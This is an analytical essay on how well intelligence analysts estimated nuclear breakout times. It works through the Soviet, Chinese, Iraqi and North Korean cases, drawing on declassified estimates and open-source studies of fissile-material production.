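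The same report contains the forecast of the Soviet bomb that most resembles a modern breakout estimate. As a worst case, the analysts assumed that the Soviet programme would advance from June 1947 at the speed of the American one. The United States had started its first reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit". The Soviet Union tested its bomb four months before that date.

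By 1949 American analysts had raised their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. In a covering note on the estimate of 1 July, Gordon Arneson of the State Department put the accumulated stock at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide. Most of the ore mined each year came from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Arneson now thought heavy water was the bottleneck. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator to slow neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going, and the two practical choices were heavy water and graphite. American intelligence had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviet Union was relying on heavy water alone, Arneson wrote, it could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because there were signs that the Soviet Union had finished a plant for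 extracting plutonium, which it would have had little reason to build without a reactor to supply it.

Only the last of these clues was good. A graphite reactor made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the Soviet Union could barely support the one such reactor it had in 1949. CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written after the test, worked backwards from the explosion and concluded that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948, which means the July estimate had missed a reactor that had been running for about nine months.

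The forecast gave two dates, and its accuracy depends on which one is used. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the CIA had not been taken by surprise and had erred by "a few months", which is roughly true of the earliest date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman then read out the other date, which was wrong by nearly four years. Breakout time corresponds to the earliest date, because it is meant to show how soon the danger could arise. The Soviet estimates still failed by that stricter standard, since the bomb arrived before every "earliest" date on record, which made even those dates too late to serve as a warning.

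The American timetable was a poor lower limit because the Soviet Union had advantages that the Manhattan Project had lacked. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and could read the official American history of the project. The Soviet Union also had spies inside it, and Burr estimates that espionage saved a year or two. One of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, had helped to derive the value function used in enrichment calculations. He was arrested some months after the hearing. The CIA office maintained until at least 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the project.

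There are also organisational explanations. Steury counts about eighty estimates by the office between 1946 and 1949, none of them on the Soviet atomic programme, and suggests that analysts trained as scientists were uncomfortable with evidence from secret informants. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that the United States had done well against Germany because one general controlled all atomic intelligence, and that it lost this advantage after the war. These accounts help explain why nobody reconciled the two uranium figures. Six days after Truman's announcement, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates of ore supply that rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data.

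### China and the wrong fissile material

Fifteen years later, analysts had overhead photographs, which gave them two ways to estimate the timing of the Chinese bomb. One was to track construction at the test site. Pictures taken between 6 and 9 August 1964 showed a 325-foot tower near Lop Nor, in the western desert, with bunkers and instrument positions being built around it. In CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a special estimate dated 26 August, the American intelligence agencies judged that the site could be ready in about two months.

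The other clock was the material. The only Chinese reactor that the analysts had identified as able to make plutonium for weapons was a small one at Baotou, which the estimate spells Pao-t'ou. From the state of construction in successive photographs, they thought that it had started up in late 1963 at the earliest and more probably in early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months, and more likely two years, from start-up to a device ready for testing. Their earliest date followed by addition:

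**late 1963 + 18 months = mid-1965**

Like a breakout estimate, this forecast starts with a known plant, adds a production time and gives an earliest date. The analysts stated that it assumed Baotou was China's only operating production reactor. They also considered other possible sources of material. China might have finished a larger reactor that Soviet engineers had helped to start, perhaps in Sichuan, a province the analysts had seen only partly photographed. Such a reactor could have supplied enough plutonium for a test by the end of 1964. China might also have obtained material abroad, though almost certainly not from the Soviet Union after the two governments quarrelled.

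The analysts thought another source was unlikely. They had photographed much of the area around almost every place with signs of atomic work, and about half of all the places where geography would permit a reactor. Finding nothing in a search like that should lower suspicion only a little. If there is a one in two chance that a second plant exists, and it could equally well be in any of the possible places, searching half of them and finding nothing lowers that chance to one in three. The real search was better than that because it concentrated on the likelier places, but the analysts themselves described a limit to its reach.

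They also found it "incongruous" that China was preparing a test site so far ahead of a device. They attributed this to the unevenness of Chinese programmes, in which some facilities lagged and others were grander than the country could use, and to the remoteness of Lop Nor, which might have led the Chinese to start early. One of the lagging facilities they cited was the plant at Lanzhou for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, an older method than the centrifuge. On balance they expected no test until after the end of 1964, though they said they could not rule out an earlier one.

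China exploded its first device on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate. The timing the analysts inferred from the test site was right to within a couple of weeks, but the earliest date from the plutonium calculation was about eight months too late. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), a later American estimate, says the device used uranium-235, so its fissile material did not come from the reactor at Baotou.

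A device made from the Baotou reactor's plutonium might well have taken until 1965 or 1966, so the test did not refute that calculation. The estimate was wrong because the analysts assumed that China had no other route to fissile material. A modern calculation for declared sites is most vulnerable to the same error. The episode is also a reason not to measure material alone. In August 1964 the construction at Lop Nor gave the analysts unusually clear evidence of weaponisation, but they discounted it because it conflicted with their estimate of the material.

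### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA inspected the fuel of its two research reactors, one supplied by France and the other by the Soviet Union. Iraq invaded Kuwait in early August 1990. In mid-August its leaders ordered engineers to divert the highly enriched uranium in that fuel and build a nuclear weapon within six months. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) is the fullest public account. David Albright took part in the inspections after the war, and he drew on IAEA reports, Iraqi documents and interviews with people on both sides. Much of the detail about plans and schedules comes from the Iraqis, who had hidden the whole effort until 1995.

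The reactors' highly enriched fuel contained 39.5 kg of uranium in 175 fuel elements, at an average enrichment of about 84% before use. That is about 33 kg of uranium-235, a third more than the IAEA's significant quantity. Iraq therefore already had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by the agency's measure, without enriching any itself, but it still had to extract the uranium from the fuel and convert it to a usable form. The French fuel contained about 12 kg at 93%, somewhat less than the 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium Iraq had set as the goal for its own plants. The rest came from the Soviet Union at 80%, and about half of that had become highly radioactive and less enriched after a long time in the reactor.

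The plan had four parts, and different groups worked on them at the same time:

1. A chemical plant at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, would dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium. At the planned rate of one element a day this would take almost six months.
2. A second facility there would turn the recovered uranium into metal.
3. The centrifuge group would build a small cascade of about fifty machines and raise the Soviet-supplied uranium to 93%.
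4. The weapons group would finish the explosive device.

By mid-January 1991 the chemical plant was ready. Its staff had run it without radioactive material and cut the ends off one unused French element. They had not extracted any uranium when the allied bombing began on 17 January and destroyed the building. Most of the construction and trials at the metal facility were finished. The centrifuges were much further behind. Iraq had imported parts for them, but only about 20 of its 50 rotors were good enough, and the embargo imposed over Kuwait cut off further supplies. In December the group had expected to start feeding uranium into the machines in July 1991, already far beyond the February deadline, and to need three to six months after that. According to Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme, the weapons group was considering whether it could use the uranium without further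 enrichment.

The weapons group was also late. Iraq had formally decided in 1988 to build a bomb and planned to finish the first in the summer of 1991, but by the time of the crash programme the work was about a year behind. The IAEA's inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have finished a device within the six months. Several thought it might have finished one by the end of 1991, or even by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining technical problems. Albright calls that estimate highly uncertain. A warhead small enough for an Iraqi missile would have taken considerably longer.

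By Albert Wohlstetter's reasoning, fissile material should determine when a state gets its first bomb, but in Iraq work on the weapon lagged behind work on the material. An IAEA inspector told Albright that the chemical plant could have dissolved more than one fuel element a day, but Albright thought going faster might have been pointless because the weapon was behind schedule anyway. When a state already holds highly enriched uranium, breakout time can shrink to the time needed for chemical processing, and the date of the first bomb then depends on weaponisation.

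### What outsiders expected of Iraq

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made two estimates in September 1990, both quoted in the report of the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the 2003 war. For the first, the committee assumed that Iraq would make its own fissile material without significant outside help. It estimated that Iraq would need at least three years to build a production plant, one more year to make enough material for one device, and another year or more for a stockpile of three or four weapons.

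The second estimate dealt with a crash programme and was very close to what Iraq was attempting. The committee reasoned that Iraq might conceivably have an untested weapon by the end of 1990 "if and only if" it diverted inspected material, recovered uranium from reactor fuel and had its work on firing systems and explosives well advanced. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes a US intelligence estimate for a similar scenario, in which Iraq would need six months to a year to build a device if it had a supply of highly enriched uranium. Counted from August 1990, that range runs from February to August 1991, and its later part overlaps with what the inspectors afterwards thought possible.

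According to a newspaper report that November, noted by the Washington Institute, American analysts had cited Israeli intelligence that Iraq had already assembled a basic weapon. Estimates of Iraq's time to a weapon that autumn therefore ranged from zero to about four years. Most of the spread came from different assumptions about where Iraq would get the uranium and whether it had finished the weapons work, with very little due to physics.

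The IAEA checked Iraq's nuclear fuel in November 1990, three months into the crash programme, and, as the London Review of Books (1991) reported, found no evidence of a breach. This was correct, because all the uranium was still in the fuel. Until then Iraq had only made preparations, and ordinary safeguards covered only the material.

Inspectors visited twice a year before the war, according to an inspector's account published by the IAEA. If the next visit had come in May 1991 and the war had not intervened, Iraq could have spent the winter and spring extracting uranium from the fuel. The operators meant to start with the 107 fresh and lightly used elements. At one a day from mid-January, they would have finished these in early May and recovered up to 26 kg of highly enriched uranium, minus processing losses. Inspectors would then have found most of the useful material gone.

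Iraqi officials later claimed they dropped the plan because they concluded that inspectors would detect it. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, the British committee gave a different explanation in August 1995, which was that Iraq had too little fissile material for a device. Judging by Albright's figures, whether Iraq had enough seems to depend on how much uranium a bomb is assumed to need and whether the Soviet-supplied uranium is counted. Neither explanation fits well with the fact that a chemical plant was ready for use just before the bombing.

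Iraq's crash programme is the closest thing on record to a breakout attempt that outsiders can examine. The government set a date, chose known and inspected material, aimed at a single weapon and tried to finish before anyone could respond. Unlike in the usual scenario, Iraq had no working enrichment plant and started with uranium from abroad that was already highly enriched. The case also didn't test whether detection leads to a response in time, because the bombing that ended the programme was part of a war over Kuwait and no inspector's warning had prompted it. After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had moved irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits in farmland. The IAEA eventually accounted for all the fuel intended for the crash programme and removed it from the country, as the Iraq Inquiry also records.

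### Iraq's secret enrichment

The inspectors looking for the fuel also found a second, much larger effort. Since 1981 Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium by at least five methods, at a cost of more than a billion dollars. Critics of the 2015 agreement with Iran would later say that breakout time ignores this secret route, known as sneak-out. Iraq had made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium isotopes by weight. The United States had made uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then declassified much of the technology after the war. Few governments expected anyone to revive it, and much of the equipment was not on export control lists.

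Iraq hid the equipment when inspections began in May 1991. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports, describes how the second team of inspectors traced it to a military camp. Guards refused them entry, so they photographed a convoy leaving by the back gate while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted to much of the enrichment work, and in the autumn inspectors seized a large cache of documents that proved the weapons programme existed. Four years of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted did not uncover the crash programme or the full extent of the centrifuge work. These came out only in August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of both, defected to Jordan.

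Yet the secret programme's electromagnetic machines had made only about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. Their ion sources failed, other parts were badly made, and the main plant at Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Albright estimated that even if everything had then worked as designed, Tarmiya could not have made its first 15 kg from natural uranium before mid-1993, and probably would have taken a year or two longer. He projected that Iraq would have had enough material for its first weapon by 1995.

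In September 1990 a British committee had estimated that Iraq would need at least four years to build its first device, which meant late 1994 or later. The two dates nearly agree, but the committee had assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges and had missed its main method. The estimate was about right for the wrong reasons, much as two breakout estimates for Iran can match because their errors cancel. A government that relied on the date would have done reasonably well, but if it had used the same reasoning to choose which sites to watch or bomb, it would have missed the main plant.

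### How often estimates err, and in which direction

All three of these countries had real weapons programmes, so they cannot show how often analysts raise false alarms. A wider count exists for American estimates of the 1950s and 1960s. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* covers seven National Intelligence Estimates issued between 1957 and 1966, which contained 199 testable statements about whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would come to have them. About 78% were right. The percentages work out as follows:

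| Period | Statements | False alarms | Missed cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 18 | 4 | 49% |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 8 | 13 | 87% |

In the 1950s analysts typically erred by expecting a bomb from an ally that never built one, such as West Germany, Japan or Italy. After 1960 false alarms became rare, and missed cases slightly outnumbered them. Analysts were right in 13 of 15 statements about China, so they understood quite well that it was seeking the bomb, though in 1964 they misjudged when it would have one.

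These figures measure forecasts of intention, so they do not apply to breakout time. The study excluded another 54 statements that used words such as "could" or "might", because it could not score them. It would have excluded breakout estimates for the same reason, since they describe only what a country could do. The study also tested whether the new reconnaissance satellites explained the improvement after 1958, and found little evidence that they did. Photographs can improve an estimate of capability, but American analysts who studied pictures of Indian nuclear sites learned almost nothing from them about what India would decide.

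American estimates of how far foreign nuclear programmes had progressed have erred in both directions, so an analyst could not correct them by adding or subtracting a few months. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees the failure to find weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American misestimates, describes analysts putting some programmes too far ahead and others too far behind. American analysts underestimated both the Soviet and Chinese programmes. They also underestimated Iraq's at first. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that inspectors in 1991 found Iraq much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. Twelve years later, analysts overestimated its programme.

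### Latency, and why programmes run late

Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was asking how long any given state would need to build a bomb from its current position, which is a broader question than breakout. His first complaint was that many scholars had tried to answer it without looking at fissile material. One influential dataset used ten indicators of industrial capacity. It counted three years of running a research reactor as evidence that a state had nuclear engineers, and making cars, radios or televisions as evidence that it had experts in explosives and electronics. It listed 48 states as having a latent capacity for nuclear weapons by 1992, but not North Korea, which had already taken plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor. A later dataset gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher score than North Korea in 2001, five years before the first North Korean test.

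This is a strong argument for counting material, and breakout estimates do what Sagan asked for. But he was almost as critical of technical studies that did focus on material. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues sorted countries by their access to it. They estimated that nine, including Japan, West Germany, Sweden and South Africa, could have a bomb within a year. Another fifteen with reactors but no separated material would need four years, and everyone else at least six. Of the nine, only South Africa is known to have built any, but this does not refute the estimate, which was of how soon each country could build a bomb, not whether it would. Sagan objected to the times because Wohlstetter's team had based them on American experience, and so assumed American competence and urgency. The lower limit of January 1950 for the Soviet Union had come from the same shortcut.

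In a 2006 study, Robert Harney and colleagues divided the building of a first nuclear weapon into 196 tasks. They concluded that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks, about four years, to finish after leaving the NPT. Later breakout estimates for Iran ran to months or weeks. Much of the difference arises because Harney's team counted the time to build the weapon as well as to produce its fissile material, and assumed that the state had done none of the work secretly beforehand. Sagan thought their estimate might be too low, because newcomers are less competent than the American laboratories, or too high, because newcomers might skip the testing and safety work that those laboratories required. He did not know which error was larger.

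The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, averaged over many countries instead of using the American template. Sagan reproduces its results, some of which directly concern the cases above.

| Method | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average time to significant production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge enrichment | 18 | 7 | 14 years |
| Reprocessing for plutonium | 19 | 13 | 10 years |
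| Gaseous diffusion | 6 | 5 | 6 years |
| Electromagnetic separation | 11 | 1 | 3 years |

The last row shows why Sagan distrusted such averages. Its three-year figure comes from only one country that succeeded, while Iraq worked on the same method for nine years and achieved almost nothing. Export controls have tightened and black-market suppliers have appeared since the early programmes, so the past is an uncertain guide to the delays and short cuts that a new programme would meet. Sagan concluded that any general measure of latency was likely to be "a chimera", because bomb programmes, unlike pregnancies, have no standard length.

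Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues in Sagan's summary that some of them take so long because rulers who govern through personal loyalty and patronage tend to wreck their own nuclear programmes. They choose scientists for obedience and reward people who report success. In Romania, one of his examples, the dictator's wife, Elena Ceauşescu, ran the programme and hired scientists largely according to whether they would support her candidacy for a Nobel Prize. The Iraqi records contain similar episodes. By Hamza's account, the head of the gaseous-diffusion group boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium, failed when Kamel held him to it, and blamed a rival.

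Sagan found the theory promising but incomplete. North Korea fitted Hymans's description and still produced fissile material under sanctions. Saddam Hussein's government was corrupt and afraid of its own leader, yet it got closer to a bomb than the CIA believed. The diffusion group that had failed in 1987 switched to centrifuges, bought drawings and parts from German experts, and had a machine running on uranium gas within three years. Foreign help made up for part of the delay that bad management had caused.

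Most of the delays that Hymans describes occur before a state has a working plant. A breakout estimate for a country with thousands of running centrifuges starts after that point, so the long averages in the table are no reason to lengthen it. They matter more for the steps that the country has not yet taken. In 1990, Iraq still had to recover the uranium, make it into metal and finish the device. Its government allowed six months for all three steps, but after five months it had only cut the ends off one fuel element.

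## North Korea: plutonium estimates and a hidden enrichment plant

North Korea set out openly to make a bomb from inspected reactor fuel, much as Iraq had done in secret twelve years earlier before a war interrupted it. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors who were watching its spent fuel, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. By its own account, it had extracted the plutonium by the end of June 2003. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. No other state has left the treaty and gone on to test, so this is the only case in which analysts can compare a breakout estimate with both the material produced and a nuclear explosion.

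### Calculating breakout time for plutonium

North Korea made its plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear research centre about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The reactor started up in 1986 and runs on natural uranium with a graphite moderator. Analysts call it the 5-megawatt reactor, after its electrical capacity, but its plutonium output depends on its thermal power, usually estimated at 20 to 25 megawatts. Plutonium production in such reactors is proportional to megawatt-days of operation, meaning power multiplied by running time, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*.

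De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, simulated the reactor with open-source software. At 25 megawatts without a pause it would make 8.1 kg of plutonium a year. At a more realistic 22.5 megawatts and 75% of full-time operation it would make 5.6 kg. Both results come to about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, which gives a simple rule:

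**plutonium in grams ≈ 0.9 × heat output in megawatts × days × share of full-time operation**

The reactor held 50 tonnes of uranium when North Korea unloaded it in 1994. Analysts thought each tonne had produced 500 to 700 megawatt-days of heat. At the middle of that range, the fuel would have produced 30,000 megawatt-days in total and contained about 27 kg of plutonium. The full simulation gives 27.6 kg, plus or minus 1.8.

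Breakout time also depends on the speed of reprocessing. North Korean engineers said in 2004 that their plant could handle 375 kg of uranium a day. If 50 tonnes of spent fuel contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, the plant would have separated 190 to 225 grams a day. At that rate, producing the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg would take 36 to 43 days, ignoring any losses. A state with the same reactor but no stored spent fuel would first have to run the reactor for about 17 months. A stock of spent fuel therefore shortens breakout time, much as a stock of enriched uranium does.

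Outsiders can tell from the steam above the cooling tower whether the reactor is running, but they have to infer at what power, which causes much of the disagreement about North Korea's plutonium. The Wisconsin Project calculated that the reactor would have made about 40 kg in four years of normal operation, enough for up to eight bombs. That is about 10 kg a year, more than the maximum de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt found for a 25-megawatt reactor running without interruption.

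### The plutonium that North Korea did not declare

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it recovered about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the IAEA's laboratories disproved this. Inspectors had wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the purified plutonium. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago workers purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from that in the declared product, so at least some of the waste had come from other fuel.

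Chemical analysis showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said that the undeclared plutonium might amount to grams or kilograms. Satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had camouflaged, and samples from them might have settled the question. North Korea refused access. When the agency's board demanded it, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it was due to take effect.

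The larger estimates were based on a 1989 shutdown of the reactor that lasted 70 to 100 days, long enough for the operators to replace much of the fuel. Albright reported a range of 6 to 13 kg. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *NRDC Nuclear Notebook*, the US State Department estimated 6 to 8 kg and the CIA 8 to 9 kg, while South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts estimated as much as 24 kg.

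In November 1993 American intelligence agencies used the plutonium estimate to judge whether North Korea had nuclear weapons, and put the odds that it already had one or two bombs at "better than even". The *DPRK Briefing Book* from the Nautilus Institute, a research group that follows Korean security, traces how the wording later became more certain. By November 2002 the CIA was telling Congress that the United States had assessed since the early 1990s that North Korea had one or possibly two weapons, with no mention of odds.

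That judgement may have been wrong even about the plutonium. In 2008 North Korea handed over some 18,000 pages of operating records. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, cites reports that these showed no removal of plutonium from the reactor before 1992. He concludes that the experts were simply wrong, but that is too strong because it leaves the IAEA's samples unexplained. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume no early removal in their main scenario, but they also model one in which North Korea replaced the whole core in 1989. This adds about 5 kg, roughly one bomb's worth, to their estimate of the stockpile in 2020.

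In 1994, inspectors could have determined whether the reactor still held its original fuel load from 1986 by measuring rods taken from known positions. North Korea had told them that unloading would take two months. It then used a faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, worked round the clock and removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. Within days the agency declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

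### From the freeze to the breakout

The American government estimated that the unloaded fuel, about 8,000 rods, held enough plutonium for four or five bombs. The United States began to seek sanctions and considered reinforcing its troops in South Korea. In June the former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and the talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, and resident inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime.

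North Korea kept the spent fuel and the plant that could reprocess it, so its breakout time stayed at weeks or months throughout the freeze. The agreement depended on inspectors detecting any restart immediately and on North Korea having something to lose by restarting.

In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium stopped the oil in November, and the breakout followed quickly. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), which uses the initials of the country's official name, and Froscher (2019), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, give the dates:

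- 12 December 2002: North Korea announced the end of the freeze.
- 22 December: it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras.
- 27 December: it ordered the inspectors to leave.
- 10 January 2003: it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.
- Mid-January to the end of June: by its own account, it reprocessed all 8,000 rods.

Reprocessing 50 tonnes in about five and a half months works out to about 300 kg a day, which is slower than the stated capacity. At that pace, North Korea would have had its first 8 kg of plutonium around the beginning of March, nine or ten weeks after it expelled the inspectors. This is the closest the historical record comes to a measured breakout time, but it relies on North Korean officials' statements about a plant that nobody else was monitoring.

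A year later, North Korea invited Americans to Yongbyon. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited on 8 January 2004 with four others, and his testimony appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea* (2004). The reactor was running again. A thin sheet of ice covered the storage pool, and many of the canisters that had held the rods were open or missing. When Hecker asked about the canisters that were still closed, his hosts let him pick one and open it under water, and it was empty. In a conference room they showed him a glass jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal. The jar was heavy and slightly warm, although the building was unheated, and a radiation counter responded when they brought it near. Hecker could not prove that the metal was plutonium, or that it came from these rods.

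He was more cautious about the weapon. He told his hosts that a deterrent required plutonium metal, a working device and a way to deliver it. He had seen good evidence only for the metal, and had met nobody who could persuade him that North Korea could build a device. He asked to meet such people, but the officials said there was not enough time.

### How well the estimates held

In December 2002, before the inspectors left, *Beyond the Agreed Framework* (Sokolski 2002) forecast what North Korea could do if it ended the freeze. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research group in Washington, expected the stored fuel to yield 25 to 30 kg of plutonium within weeks of the plant restarting. Albright had estimated 25 kg, plus or minus 8, in 1994, and Hecker later used the same range as Sokolski. Sokolski's forecast of weeks was too short for the whole stock, which took more than five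 months to process, but about right for enough plutonium for the first bomb.

The agreement on the amount is weaker evidence than it appears, because De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt took their figure for the fuel's heat output from earlier work by Albright and a colleague. Their simulation therefore checks the reactor physics but not how long or at what power the reactor had run. No outsider has weighed the plutonium. At least four of the six devices North Korea later tested used plutonium, so it had extracted some, but the tests did not show how much.

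American forecasts of when North Korea would have a weapon fared worse.

| Date | American forecast or judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | A plutonium device possible in two to five years | First test after 15 years |
| February 1992 | A weapon in a few months to a couple of years | First test after more than 14 years |
| November 1993 | Better than even chance of one or two weapons already | Never confirmed; first test after nearly 13 years |

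The freeze explains part of the delay, and a forecast of what North Korea could do doesn't predict what it would do. The interval after 2003 is more informative, since by then the government had said that it was building a deterrent. North Korea tested 45 months after leaving the treaty and about 43 months after it would have had its first 8 kg of plutonium. According to Hymans, the explosion released only 0.2 to 1 kiloton, by far the weakest first test on record. In Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*, Hecker estimated that North Korea had separated 40 to 50 kg before the test, enough for six to eight bombs, so a shortage of plutonium did not delay it.

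The 43 months are not a reliable measure of how long North Korea needed for weaponisation. It may have had a device earlier and waited for political reasons, or it may have begun the design work long before 2003. Since the 1980s, American intelligence had reported tests of the kind of conventional explosives a plutonium bomb requires. But the weak result suggests that the engineers still had serious problems in 2006, after more than three years with ample plutonium.

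### The enrichment plant

In the November 2002 paper that described the plutonium, the CIA also warned of a second route to a bomb, through enriched uranium. According to Froscher, who led the agency's analysis of foreign nuclear programmes, the CIA reported that North Korea had recently begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials. It also reported that the country was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, as soon as the middle of the decade. In March 2003 James Kelly, the American diplomat who had made the accusation in Pyongyang, told Congress that production could be "months and not years" away.

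American intelligence had already raised one false alarm about a hidden site. In 1998 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium works. In May 1999 North Korea admitted American inspectors in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and they found that the site was unsuitable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Froscher thinks the agency probably made the mistake partly because it was already convinced that North Korea would cheat.

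Confidence in the uranium warning faded too. The Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed* notes that the CIA's public reports grew vaguer during 2003, until one did not mention the programme. In January 2004 Kim Gye-gwan, North Korea's deputy foreign minister, told Hecker's group that the country had no enrichment facilities and no scientists trained for the work. Hymans wrote in early 2010 that the warning was suspect because it had relied largely on purchases of the same kind of aluminium tubes that had misled analysts about Iraq.

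In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said they had started building it in April 2009 and that it had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Hecker doubted anyone could have installed so many machines so quickly without practice at another site. North Korea said the plant was making reactor fuel. By the formula used for Iran, a plant of that capacity would produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in about seven months. That is 1.7 significant quantities a year, close to the output the CIA had forecast.

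The 2002 warning was therefore right that an enrichment programme existed, and its critics overstated their case. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it was right about the date. "As soon as mid-decade" was an earliest date, so a plant completed in 2010 would not contradict it, and an earlier plant elsewhere might have been ready by then. As with China in 1964, a count of the known reactor's plutonium would have missed the enriched uranium, but this time analysts had identified the enrichment route and could not measure it.

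Outsiders still cannot measure North Korea's uranium enrichment well. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board that there were undeclared enrichment plants at both Yongbyon and Kangson, near Pyongyang. The agency was also monitoring a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the Kangson plant. That September South Korea's unification minister said that North Korea might have as much as 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment, that would be 72 significant quantities. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimated that North Korea had about 40 kg of plutonium in 2020, or five significant quantities, after deducting losses and the amount used in nuclear tests.

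The two figures differ in reliability as well as size. The plutonium estimate has a margin of error of only 8 kg either way, because satellites have recorded when the reactor ran. A centrifuge plant emits no plume of steam, and outsiders who see only its roof have to guess how many machines it holds, how good they are and how long they run. The outlook for plutonium is also less certain than it was. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* and a similar study concern a newer, larger reactor at Yongbyon.

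A 2024 estimate puts the old reactor's output at up to 6 kg of plutonium a year. Open Nuclear Network's *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* calculates that the new reactor could make up to 15 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, or 20 kg if the operators changed the fuel very quickly. Satellites could provide some evidence of this by showing how long each shutdown lasts, which limits how much fuel the operators can replace.

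### A significant quantity or a test

Whether the breakout estimate gave good warning depends on what it was supposed to warn of. Hymans compares a state's first significant quantity of fissile material with its first nuclear test as markers of when it becomes a nuclear power. He observes that governments had gradually switched from the test to the material without ever deciding to. In 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, replied "What's the difference?" when asked whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them.

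Albert Wohlstetter made the case for counting the material. He concluded from his argument about timely warning that a government days from a usable bomb in effect already has one. A test is also not always necessary. The United States dropped an untested uranium design on Hiroshima, and Israel is widely believed to have built an arsenal without an acknowledged test.

Hymans answers that Israel is an exception that few states would want to copy. A test is public and hard to dispute, whereas estimates of material require guesswork and leave room for political pressure. He also objects to the assumption that a state can easily build a bomb once it has the material, and his main evidence is North Korea. The weak explosion of 2006 suggested to him that the country was still not a nuclear weapon state, many years after Washington had begun to treat it as one. Hecker, by contrast, wrote in slides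 from 2008, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that North Korea had the bomb "but not much of a nuclear arsenal".

| Outcome counted | Approximate date | Time after leaving the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 kg of separated plutonium | March 2003 | Under two months |
| First test | October 2006 | 45 months |
| A more successful test | May 2009 | 76 months |

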